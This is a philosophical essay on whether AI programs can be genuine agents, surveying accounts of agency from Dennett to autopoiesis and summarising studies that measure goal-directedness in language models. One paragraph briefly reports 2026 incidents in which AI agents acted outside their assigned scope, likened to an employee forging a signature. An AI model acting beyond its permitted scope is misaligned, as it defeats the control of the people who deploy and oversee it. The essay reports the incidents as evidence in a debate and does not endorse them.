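A sentence on paper is about Vienna only because people use it that way. A person's thought about Vienna seems to be about Vienna whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers say that the sentence has "derived intentionality" and the thought has "original intentionality", where "intentionality" means being about something. This distinction gives critics another argument for premise 2:

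1. To act for a goal of its own, a system must have states that are about the goal without anyone having to interpret them.
2. A program's states are about things only because people interpret them.
3. So no program acts for a goal of its own.

The second premise is open to doubt. An AI agent's record of a file changes when the file changes and guides what the agent does with the file, even if nobody reads the record. Ma and Kanai count such causal links with the environment as facts about the system, unlike meanings that an interpreter assigns. Even Lerchner grants that sensors can connect a robot's symbols to the things they refer to, and denies only that this makes those things meaningful to the robot.

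Daniel Dennett argued that people's intentionality is derived too. He imagined a person who builds a robot to protect the capsule in which he will lie frozen for several centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots, and it may come to pursue goals that its owner never considered. Dennett thought that if the robot's states have only derived meaning because somebody designed it to serve his survival, then ours do too, because natural selection shaped us to pass on genes. A critic can reply that natural selection is not a designer and interprets nothing. This is a real difference in origin, but the critic also has to explain why origin should matter to what people and robots can do now.

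Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid much of this dispute by asking what the leading theories of belief and desire imply. On one widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The Smallville agent was disposed to act in ways that would bring about a party, so on this theory it wanted one. They admit that some theories are stricter. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a full-fledged belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness would be at most a borderline case of a believer. On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in the prospect of it, so a system that cannot feel would have no desires.

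### Does an agent have to be conscious?

In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended "biological naturalism", which Lerchner summarises as the view that consciousness may depend on the processes that keep living things alive. Lerchner considers this an empirical hypothesis, while he presents his own argument as a matter of logic. He also allows that a non-living artefact could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. Seth is more cautious than Lerchner about arguments from simulation. He is one of Chandaria's co-authors, and their paper cites him as making a similar point about storms and calculators.

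Even if Seth or Lerchner is right about consciousness, premise 2 follows only if agency requires consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto use the converse, that consciousness requires agency. They argue that if this is true, and computation alone does not produce agency, then computation alone does not produce consciousness. Their argument assumes something very close to premise 2, so it cannot support premise 2.

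A better reason to think that agents must be conscious is that a being seems able to act on its own behalf only if things can go well or badly for it, and it is hard to see how they could if it feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could be moved by duty without feeling any pleasure at the prospect, and that if intelligent aliens landed, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. These examples show that we can attribute desires without first settling the question of consciousness, but not that a being without consciousness could have desires, because the dutiful person is conscious and the aliens might be.

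Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give a simpler counterexample, the bacterium, which they say has basic agency without conscious awareness. They deny that current AI systems are agents, because designers set the systems' objectives in advance, but they leave open the possibility of non-conscious artificial agents. Corporations are a less convincing example. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, notes that they can own property and make contracts without being conscious. But corporations make decisions through conscious people, so they do not show that a system containing no consciousness could act.

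Jaeger and his allies can hardly make consciousness a condition of agency, because their standard example of an agent is a bacterium, to which they attribute no awareness. Other critics could stop counting the bacterium as an agent and require consciousness, but premise 1 would then be harder to defend. The Chinese room answers questions as well as a native speaker, even though Searle thinks it understands nothing. Nasuto and Bishop imagine a "zombie mouse" that finds food and avoids predators exactly as a real mouse does, without experience or genuine agency. If such a mouse is possible, a machine might do all of a person's work without either. Lerchner expects AGI to be a powerful tool without experience, so he accepts that a computer could reach human-level intelligence.

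## Which accounts of agency can a computer program meet?

One program that is a genuine agent would refute premise 2, and opponents of the premise usually rely on functional accounts of agency to find one. Some of these accounts are so loose that a thermostat might meet them, while others exclude even bacteria.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and desires and works out what it should do given them. Someone playing against a chess program cannot calculate what every transistor will do, but she can assume that the program wants to win and rightly expect it to take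 her queen if she leaves it unprotected.

On Dennett's view, a system has goals if attributing them to it helps us predict and understand its behaviour. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses this as the minimum standard for being goal-directed. A chess program meets the standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help us predict what it will do. Dung adds that such goals don't exist only in the observer's mind, since Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals, reveals real patterns in behaviour. For example, a chess program responds to different threats with different moves, but the moves all protect its king.

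If meeting Dennett's standard is enough for genuine agency, chess programs have been counterexamples to premise 2 for decades. Critics such as Keshet deny that a useful description is enough, and Dung agrees that agency requires more than being predictable in this way. A more convincing account would identify which features of the system make the description useful.

### The mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

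Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand square. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

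If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30, so it should go right. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse discover this over repeated trials, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It should also go left if q keeps its original value but p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slide the wrong way. A mouse that switches in both cases is choosing its direction because of where that direction leads. But the mouse must be able to find out about the change. A mouse that still goes right after the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once is no less of an agent.

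A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch on the heater in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts when actions have different effects but the finished program generally does not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Critics of AI say something similar about machines in general.

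An AI agent that writes software is a harder case. The numbers in its language model usually stay fixed after training, which makes it look like one of those finished programs. But suppose the command it uses to run tests now erases the company's database, and a note in the project files warns about this. A competent agent reads the note and stops using the command without being retrained. One could object that the model is still applying the same fixed rule, only to different text. Whether the agent passes depends on whether its policy is the model's rule alone or the behaviour of the whole system, including its notes and its record of what has happened so far. The whole system is the better choice, because the model alone cannot edit a file or run a test.

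A bacterium probably fails Kenton and colleagues' definition. If sugar became poisonous, an individual cell would presumably keep swimming towards it, although natural selection might eventually produce cells that avoided it. The bacterium is like the thermostat in that the process that made it can adapt to the change but the individual cannot. The critics could reply that the definition leaves out the kind of agency that bacteria have. But the ability to adjust when one's actions start to have different effects is obviously useful for human-level intellectual work. If bacteria have agency without this ability, it is less clear why such work should require their kind of agency.

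### Habits, goals and reasons

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and later learns, away from the lever, that the food makes it ill. If the rat presses out of habit, it will keep pressing for a while, but if it presses to get the food, it will press less as soon as it returns to the lever. Psychologists call the second kind of behaviour "goal-directed control" and test for it in animals with experiments like this one.

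Programs trained by reinforcement learning differ in a similar way. A "model-free" program learns how valuable each action tends to be in each situation. A "model-based" program chooses by representing which situations its actions lead to and how valuable those situations are. If one outcome loses its value, the model-based program can change its choice at once, while the model-free program has to learn from new experience.

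Dung reports an argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that model-based programs act for reasons because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead to the positions a move could lead to and estimates how good they are. If Butlin is right, some programs meet a version of the view that to act is to act for a reason, which otherwise seems the hardest account of agency for a machine to meet.

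Dung thinks that acting for reasons, as philosophers traditionally understand it, takes more than this. A person's brain also calculates how to guide her hand towards a cup, but she is unaware of these calculations, so they are not her reasons for anything. He suggests that a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or rejecting them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways of acting for reasons. If reflection is necessary, neither Butlin's programs nor most animals act for reasons. A critic who requires reflection for agency therefore could no longer use the bacterium as an example of an agent.

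### Five dimensions of agency

Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of setting a single threshold, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. He thinks only goal-directedness is essential, and that the other four dimensions do not amount to agency without it. The table applies his dimensions to a 2026 AI agent that writes software.

| Dimension | What it involves | The AI agent |
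|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and despite disturbances. At a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes. | High within a task. It tries another repair when one fails, and can compare several. |
| Autonomy | Starting one's own behaviour. At a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. | Mixed. It works for hours by itself, but usually after a person starts it, and most of its learning took place in training. |
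| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help. | High inside a computer system, if it has permission to change files. Low in the physical world. |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another, over a long period. | Considerable for tasks that take people hours, and less certain for longer projects. |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, with beliefs and the ability to reflect on them. | Disputed. It can state and revise reasons, but these may not be what produced its actions. |

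In Dung's view, a language model that only answers prompts lacks autonomy and efficacy. Giving it tools and a program that keeps it running increases both without changing its neural network. A person's efficacy also depends on circumstances, which is one reply to the possible objection that this makes agents too easy to create. Dung says that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, lacks efficacy but scores high on every other dimension of agency.

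A bacterium starts its own behaviour and the AI agent usually does not, but the AI agent is far better at planning. Dung's account therefore gives no single answer to which of them is more of an agent. His account alone cannot refute premise 2, because he assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible. He argues that an account that ruled them out would be useless for comparing AI systems, and would imply that a machine that behaved and functioned exactly as a person does was not an agent. Searle would have accepted a very similar implication, at least for a machine that only ran a program.

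### What the experiments show

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task at which a model fails half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this "time horizon" at about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from 2025, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These results are good evidence of planning, since it is hard to finish such long tasks without making later steps fit earlier ones. They do not show that a system has goals of its own, because the testers decide what counts as finishing the task.

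A system can also fail through lack of ability and not through lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tower, and random choices give an average height of 15 cm. A model that could build to 18 cm but averages 17 cm has a goal-directedness of (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are weak.

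In one task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the highest possible tower. Each measurement contained a random error, so it made sense to measure each block several times. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only job. All eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among those that came closest.

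The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, distinct from skill. This supports Dennett's approach, because a stable trait helps predict what a model will do next. But the experiment covered only goals stated in the prompt, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues also point out that training may have given the models competing goals, such as keeping answers short. A model that measures too little may therefore be serving another goal that also came from its developers.

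Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model has anything like a belief about where its goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, mazes drawn in text and asked it to move to a goal one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

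They also trained a separate, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity. The reconstruction got about 70% of the squares right and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. An average of about 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the maze had looked like the reconstruction. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than the absence of a goal, although some of these moves must fit the reconstruction by coincidence, since there are only four possible moves.

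However, when Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves did not reliably change. Their experiment therefore provides evidence that the model contains something like a map, but does not show that the model uses it to choose moves. A defender of machine agency needs evidence of both, because on many functional accounts a belief has to help cause the action.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted outside their assigned scope. Such behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that a program does only what people want. It is weaker evidence of an intrinsic goal, because a system can break rules to complete the task it was given, just as an employee might forge a signature to meet her manager's deadline.

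### Agency relative to a frame of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency is relative, much as a train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track. The paper starts from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. It argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make.

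Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes. For example, when someone uses a stick to feel her way, the agent could be the person alone or the person and the stick together. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, a coarser one contains a single agent, and both models are accurate.

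Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock rolling downhill could have the goal of reaching the bottom. The same problem arises in mathematics, because if every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with a system that values nothing. Adaptation also depends on a choice, because an observer can describe a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs as either adapting or staying the same. The same choice decided whether the AI agent that read the warning about the database had changed its policy.

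If Abel and colleagues are right, premise 2 is incomplete in the same way as the statement that the passenger is moving, since it might be true in one frame and false in another. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That doesn't follow, since the passenger's speed relative to the track is an objective fact. A better objection is that some frames are much more reasonable than others. An observer who drew the mouse's boundary through the middle of its body would find its behaviour very hard to explain. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that predictive power might guide it, which brings their view close to Dennett's. Their argument is philosophical, and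 they leave a formal proof to future work.

### Are these accounts too generous?

A common objection to functional accounts is that they count thermostats as agents. This objection works against accounts that require only that a system be usefully described as an agent or respond in a simple way to its environment. It doesn't work against the account by Kenton and colleagues, because a thermostat fails their test. Defenders of graded accounts can also accept that a thermostat has a trace of agency, but they would still need to give critics a reason to think that more of the same thing eventually amounts to genuine agency.

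Kagan and colleagues worry instead that two systems can behave alike while working in completely different ways. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own earlier activity changes how it transforms information. A thermostat does not meet this condition, but a program that learns while it runs does, and they say that the material a system is made of makes no difference. They regard the condition as necessary but not sufficient for agency. Their worry is a good reason to study how a program works as well as what it does, but it is no reason to think that programs cannot be agents.

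*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which some of what an agent does must be "up to" it. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does must also reflect what it has learned and done as an individual. By this standard, a Mars rover is not an agent, and neither were the language models of 2024. Single-celled organisms are not agents either, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on individual experience. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think an artificial agent might be possible if engineers combined the memory and planning of the Smallville characters with tools like Coscientist, which lets a language model design and run chemistry experiments.

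Others suspect that a language model acts only jointly with people. This is plausible for a chatbot that helps someone write a letter, since the person decides what the letter is for, corrects it and sends it. It is less plausible for an AI agent that spends hours repairing a program while nobody is watching. People built the agent, started it and gave it a goal, but a surgeon also depends on her teachers, her hospital and the patient who asks for the operation. Joint action also does not exclude agency, since two people who carry a sofa downstairs together are both agents. A critic would need to show that the program is more like an object people handle than like a participant in the action.

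Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines in social life, not a property of individuals. These attributions affect who is held responsible for what happens, and they warn that companies may benefit if the public blames an "agent" for harm their products caused. This is a good reason to be careful about assigning blame, but the account does not help defend premise 2, because the critics need a kind of agency that organisms have regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If agency depends on social attribution, a society could grant it to programs, and bacteria could not have had any before there were people to attribute it to them.

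The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, whereas Barandiaran suggested that it may be intelligence without agency. Kagan and colleagues list interactivity, autonomy and adaptability among the features that Floridi associates with agency, and none of these obviously requires a mind. An AI agent that reads error messages, works unsupervised and changes its approach seems to have all three. If these features are enough for genuine agency, premise 2 is false, but human-level AI might still be impossible because machines lack intelligence. Floridi and Barandiaran could agree about everything the AI agent does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because Barandiaran also requires an agent's activity to help keep it in existence.

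## Does agency require being alive?

The idea that an agent's activity must help keep it in existence comes from philosophers and biologists who take living things as their model. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* traces it to the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work inspired a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela on purpose in self-producing systems. Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues then developed the idea. If the idea is right, premise 2 has a simpler defence than Searle's, because a program, unlike a cell, does not have to keep rebuilding itself to avoid falling apart.

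### How a cell makes itself

A car factory makes cars, but it does not make the factory. A cell mostly makes more of itself, including the boundary that encloses it. Jaeger explains this self-production, or autopoiesis, using a model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, in which three processes depend on one another:

1. Metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules, including proteins, nucleic acids such as DNA, and the fatty molecules that form membranes.
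2. These molecules fold into working shapes and assemble into larger structures. A new protein is only a chain, and it folds properly only if conditions inside the cell, such as acidity and salt concentration, stay within narrow limits.
3. A membrane keeps the interior within those limits, using proteins that let nutrients in and push waste out.

Metabolism and protein folding produce the cell's membrane and transport proteins, and metabolism in turn needs folded proteins as enzymes, so the processes form a circle. Biologists call this kind of organisation "closure", meaning that the system itself produces every process that keeps it going. The cell still needs food and gives off waste, so closure doesn't mean isolation. A candle flame also takes in fuel and keeps its shape while matter passes through it, but it lacks closure because it doesn't make the wick that holds it in place.

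Jaeger derives goals from this circle. A cell that stops producing itself soon ceases to exist, so he calls continued existence its primary intrinsic goal, one that nobody told it to pursue. The cell doesn't need to know it has this goal. To stay alive, it also has to behave in ways that suit its surroundings, as the bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. Jaeger thinks an agent must both produce itself and behave in such ways, and that an algorithm does neither on its own behalf. He admits that an algorithm can have a purpose and even select among tasks, but says the purpose always comes from a person. For example, people set a language model's task, even though it may be as general as completing text.

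He adds that people can store, erase and reload a program without affecting how well it works, whereas an organism has to use energy to persist. The point about storage is weaker than it looks, because some organisms can be stored too. Microbiologists keep bacteria in freezers for years, and the cells grow and swim again after thawing. A frozen bacterium presumably isn't doing anything, but nobody concludes from this that the thawed one is not an agent. Jaeger could reply that the thawed cell must restart its metabolism or die, while a program can sit idle on a running computer indefinitely. That is a real difference, but it concerns what a system has to do while it is running rather than whether it can be stored.

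### Hardware and software in a cell

Jaeger's argument about embodiment starts from the separation of hardware and software that makes computers so flexible. The tape of a Turing machine does not build the head that reads it. In a cell, however, genes encode the enzymes that read them. The genes specify only the order of the building blocks in each protein, which then folds through a physical process that depends on conditions the whole cell regulates. Jaeger therefore concludes that a cell's hardware and software are inseparable aspects of one process. In a robot, engineers supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. To be embodied as a cell is, the program would have to produce its own hardware to its own specifications.

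López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also start from self-production, but argue that a cell keeps something like a separation between code and machinery. A DNA sequence is a relatively inert record that stays much the same while other molecules read it and act. They credit the mathematician John von Neumann with showing that open-ended construction needs this distinction between a description and whatever interprets it. So the cell is distinctive because its description and its machinery produce each other.

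It is not obvious why this should matter for agency. A woman's decision to change jobs doesn't seem to depend on her having made her own enzymes. Jaeger's best answer is that something that builds and repairs itself has a stake in what happens, unlike something that other people build and repair. The argument about embodiment then depends on the argument about intrinsic goals. It also leaves open whether a computer could reproduce a cell's closure, which is a separate question about what is computable.

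### Individuality, normativity and asymmetry

In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues turned the same idea into a definition with three conditions, which we can apply to a system without first deciding whether it is alive.

Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) explains that if an outside agent had to draw the boundary, there would be an infinite regress, presumably because something would have to draw the outside agent's boundary too. A bacterium draws its own boundary by making a membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues can therefore answer the claim that an agent's boundary depends on the observer, since the membrane would be there even if nobody looked.

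Normativity means that things can go well or badly for a system by a standard that comes from the system itself. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it sustains the cell's metabolism, and a poison that damages the membrane is bad for it. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) distinguishes setting such a standard from acting on it, and models both. In the model, a minimal metabolism determines what is good for the system, and a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients steers the system towards it. A thermostat only follows a standard that its owner set. The paper also argues that the standard must allow degrees. If the only distinction were between living and dead, a cell could never do badly and then recover.

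Asymmetry of interaction means that the system is the source of what it does. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a nurse looking after a patient. The care serves the patient's goals, but the nurse is the one acting. Similarly, if the wind pushes someone towards her bicycle, she has not reached for it.

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) notes that these conditions require no mental states or representations, so bacteria can meet them. The paper's own account adds a minimal kind of representation.

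In a paper last revised in March 2026, Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to ChatGPT. They think it does not meet the condition of individuality because it is hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text that the model is processing, the network of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. None of these produces or sustains itself.

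They argue that ChatGPT fails the test of normativity because its trainers chose the measure of error and nothing happens to the model if it gets an answer wrong. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when someone asks, but never does so unprompted. That observation is poor evidence about the AI agent that writes software, because it runs tests and corrects its work without a reminder. They could still reply that the agent's existence doesn't depend on getting the work right.

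They are more generous about asymmetry, and say that a model with tools, planning and a memory partly meets this condition. A model on its own only responds to prompts, and they compare it to something rolling down a slope. But each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input, and with those additions it can partly reshape the slope. They compare engineers' use of stored notes to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and writes himself instructions to get his agency back. The comparison supports both sides, because the notes restore a large part of what the hero has lost, but he already had a life and something he wanted to do with it.

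Barandiaran and Almendros also grant that a model's output is "purpose-structured". People wrote the training texts for their own purposes, so the output is structured like purposeful activity, and further training keeps it within limits that people accept. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and criticise those who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that repeat patterns in text without understanding. Jaeger firmly holds the "stochastic parrots" view. So people who agree that language models are not agents can disagree widely about what the models can do.

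Barandiaran and Almendros say it is difficult to deny that ChatGPT is an agent if one accepts a computational theory of the mind. They reject that theory because they think it confuses actions with mere outputs. A functionalist can therefore accept their description of ChatGPT and still reject their conclusion that it is not an agent.

### Goals that came from outside

Jaeger often argues from where a program's goals came from:

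1. People gave the program its goals.
2. A goal that came from outside a system is not the system's own.
3. So the program's goals are not its own.

The second step is too broad, because if an outside origin were enough to disqualify a goal, people would have few goals of their own, or none. Nobody chooses to be afraid of heights, and children learn honesty from their parents. Jaeger himself says that an organism's goal-directed behaviour often results from natural selection.

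A better criterion is what sustains the goal now. Evolution gave cats their hunger, but a cat's own body produces its hunger today, and the hunger helps keep that body going. Barandiaran and Almendros extend this criterion to human goals by describing a person as a network of habits that sustain one another and persist because she acts on them. One of the two writers identifies as a philosopher and wants to make a good contribution, so he struggles to write each line correctly, and this work helps keep him a philosopher. Such norms need not serve his metabolism. On this view, a child's honesty becomes her own when her conduct and her other commitments keep it going without her parents.

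Training does not usually do the same for a program, because a language model's numbers normally stay fixed afterwards, and its dispositions last whether or not it ever acts on them. Some methods come closer. In "constitutional AI", which Barandiaran and Almendros describe, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Further training then makes it more likely to give answers like the rewritten ones, so its own judgments help to form its later dispositions. People still write the principles and decide when training ends. Parents also give a child principles, but she goes on forming and revising her habits after they stop teaching her.

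Engineers might remove that difference by building a program that keeps learning from its own work for years. If its training gave it a slight preference for simple code, it would write simple code, and learning from that code would strengthen the preference. Eventually the program would turn down jobs that required anything complicated. Its own activity would then sustain a preference that originally came from outside. If habits can make a person's goals her own, there is no obvious reason they could not do the same for a program.

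The program would go on existing if it lost the preference, but a philosopher would also survive losing interest in philosophy. In both cases a settled way of working would end, so the program's survival does not show that nothing is at stake, as a critic could claim. The philosopher's habits do depend on a living body and the program's do not, but a critic who cites this difference still has to argue that the body must be alive. Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how this tradition defines value and normativity, and here the definition needs to specify whether a norm is what keeps the organism alive or what keeps its habits going. The first definition excludes the program but also many human goals, and the second may include the program.

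### Acting against one's own survival

A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food for a political cause. She is plainly acting, and the goal is hers, although pursuing it may kill her. Jaeger addresses cases like this in a footnote, saying that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit offspring, relatives or other members of their species. He treats human suicide as an exception and points out how much effort it takes to overcome the instinct to survive.

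We can't tell from an evolutionary explanation of self-sacrifice whose goal the prisoner is pursuing. If anything, the effort Jaeger mentions is evidence against his view, because someone who overcomes a powerful instinct for the sake of a principle other than survival is an unusually clear example of an agent.

Jaeger can make a weaker claim instead, that an agent must be a system that maintains itself, even if some of its actions do not help to maintain it. The hunger strike is not a counterexample to this claim, since the prisoner's cells are still working to keep her alive. But self-maintenance then no longer explains why the goal is hers. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this better, as the preservation of an identity made up of habits and commitments, even though preserving it harms her body. But on their account, survival is no longer the standard by which her actions succeed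 or fail.

A more fanciful case also tests the weaker claim. Suppose a pianist's body suddenly needed no food, rest or repair, and nothing could harm it. She would presumably still want to play a difficult sonata well, and would still practise. A critic might answer that she has this goal only because she grew up as a vulnerable creature who had to look after herself. But the critic has already had to give up appealing to where a goal came from. Relying on our intuitions about a being so unlike us is risky, and a pianist with nothing to fear might gradually stop wanting anything. The example also does not count against the account based on habits, because her practising still sustains her love of music. Still, it suggests that having a goal is different from being in danger of death.

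The opposite question is whether self-maintenance is enough. The bacterium meets all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, yet it cannot make plans or add two numbers. It can still be called an agent in a minimal sense, but this kind of agency clearly brings very little intelligence. Critics still need the argument from the problem of relevance to connect agency to intelligence.

### Four conditions instead of one

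López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions that other writers often treat as one. They think it is a mistake to look for a single test that separates agents from everything else.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuilds the structures that keep it going, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a whirlpool, which has order but does not maintain what produces it |
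| Goal-directedness | Responds to disturbances in ways that tend to keep it viable | A machine that pursues a target somebody else set |
| Agency | Uses expectations that arise from its own organisation to change how it deals with its surroundings | A regulator with fixed sensors and a fixed target |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, what it can do or what counts as success | A program that only adjusts its settings within a fixed framework |

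On this account, a cell could maintain itself and still not be an agent if it only repaired damage and never adjusted to what was likely to happen next. An internal state would count as an expectation, even if it wasn't conscious, if it changed the cell's behaviour in time to avoid harm and the cell itself maintained it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson object to treating agency as something that life confers without explanation. They also reject equating it with the ability to return to a preferred state, since flames and thermostats can do that, and they cite the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues as an example of this mistake. That seems unfair, because the definition requires a system to produce its own boundary and norms, which a thermostat doesn't do. Their more useful point is that a system can meet some of the conditions for agency without meeting the others. For example, chemists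 have made small synthetic compartments that grow and reproduce but show no sign of anticipating anything. Two systems may each meet a condition that the other doesn't, in which case neither ranks above the other.

They also suggest how to test for closure. An experimenter interrupts a process that the system supposedly maintains and sees whether the system restores it. If the experimenter or a host organism has to supply what is missing, the case for closure is weaker. One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, estimates how far a system maintains the parts that connect its signals to its actions:

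SCI = Σᵢ W(i) · a(i) · b(i) / Σᵢ W(i)

Here i stands for one of these parts, such as a receptor protein, and W(i) is its importance for keeping the system viable. The value of a(i) is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the part, and 0 otherwise. The value of b(i) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the connection between sensing and acting, and 0 otherwise. If a robot depends on three equally important parts of this kind and can rebuild only one, its index is 1/3. If engineers maintain all three, the index is 0. López-Díaz and Gershenson have not yet validated the index, and they warn against judging a system by any one measure.

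They conclude that a trained language model alone is not autonomous, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, power supply, sensors or the standards by which it succeeds. But they don't restrict agency to living things. A synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it had the right organisation, and a language model could be one component of it. The agent would then be the whole system, not the model. They add that a digital simulation of closure would not have closure, because the physical parts have to do the regenerating.

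This supports premise 2, since a program cannot regenerate anything physical by computation alone, but it does not support the view that every artificial system must lack agency. The support for premise 2 is also limited, because López-Díaz and Gershenson say their theory concerns biological agency. The theory describes how agency arises in organisms that maintain themselves, and does not rule out a different kind of agency in systems that do not.

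Their theory also does not support premise 1. They expect that a conventional machine may be very good at tasks while scoring low on closure. If that were still true of machines that could do human-level work, such work would not require agency of this kind.

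## Can the organisation of a living thing be computed?

López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that a digital simulation of closure would have closure, but not that someone could write one. In *Life Itself* (1991), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen went further, arguing that organisms have models that no Turing machine can compute, and that no computer could therefore completely simulate even a bacterium. If he was right and agency depends on the organisation he described, critics of AI would have a mathematical argument for premise 2. They would not need to show that a perfect simulation of an agent would not be an agent, because no such simulation could exist.

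### Rosen's three maps

Rosen began with two ways of explaining a result. If b = f(a), one can answer the question "Why b?" by pointing to a, the material, or to f, whatever turned the material into b. He used Aristotle's names for these, "material cause" and "efficient cause". Physicists explain where a planet is by its earlier position and a law of motion, but they usually can't explain why that law holds. Biologists can explain the efficient cause too. Enzymes turn a cell's nutrients into other molecules, and the enzymes are there because the cell made them.

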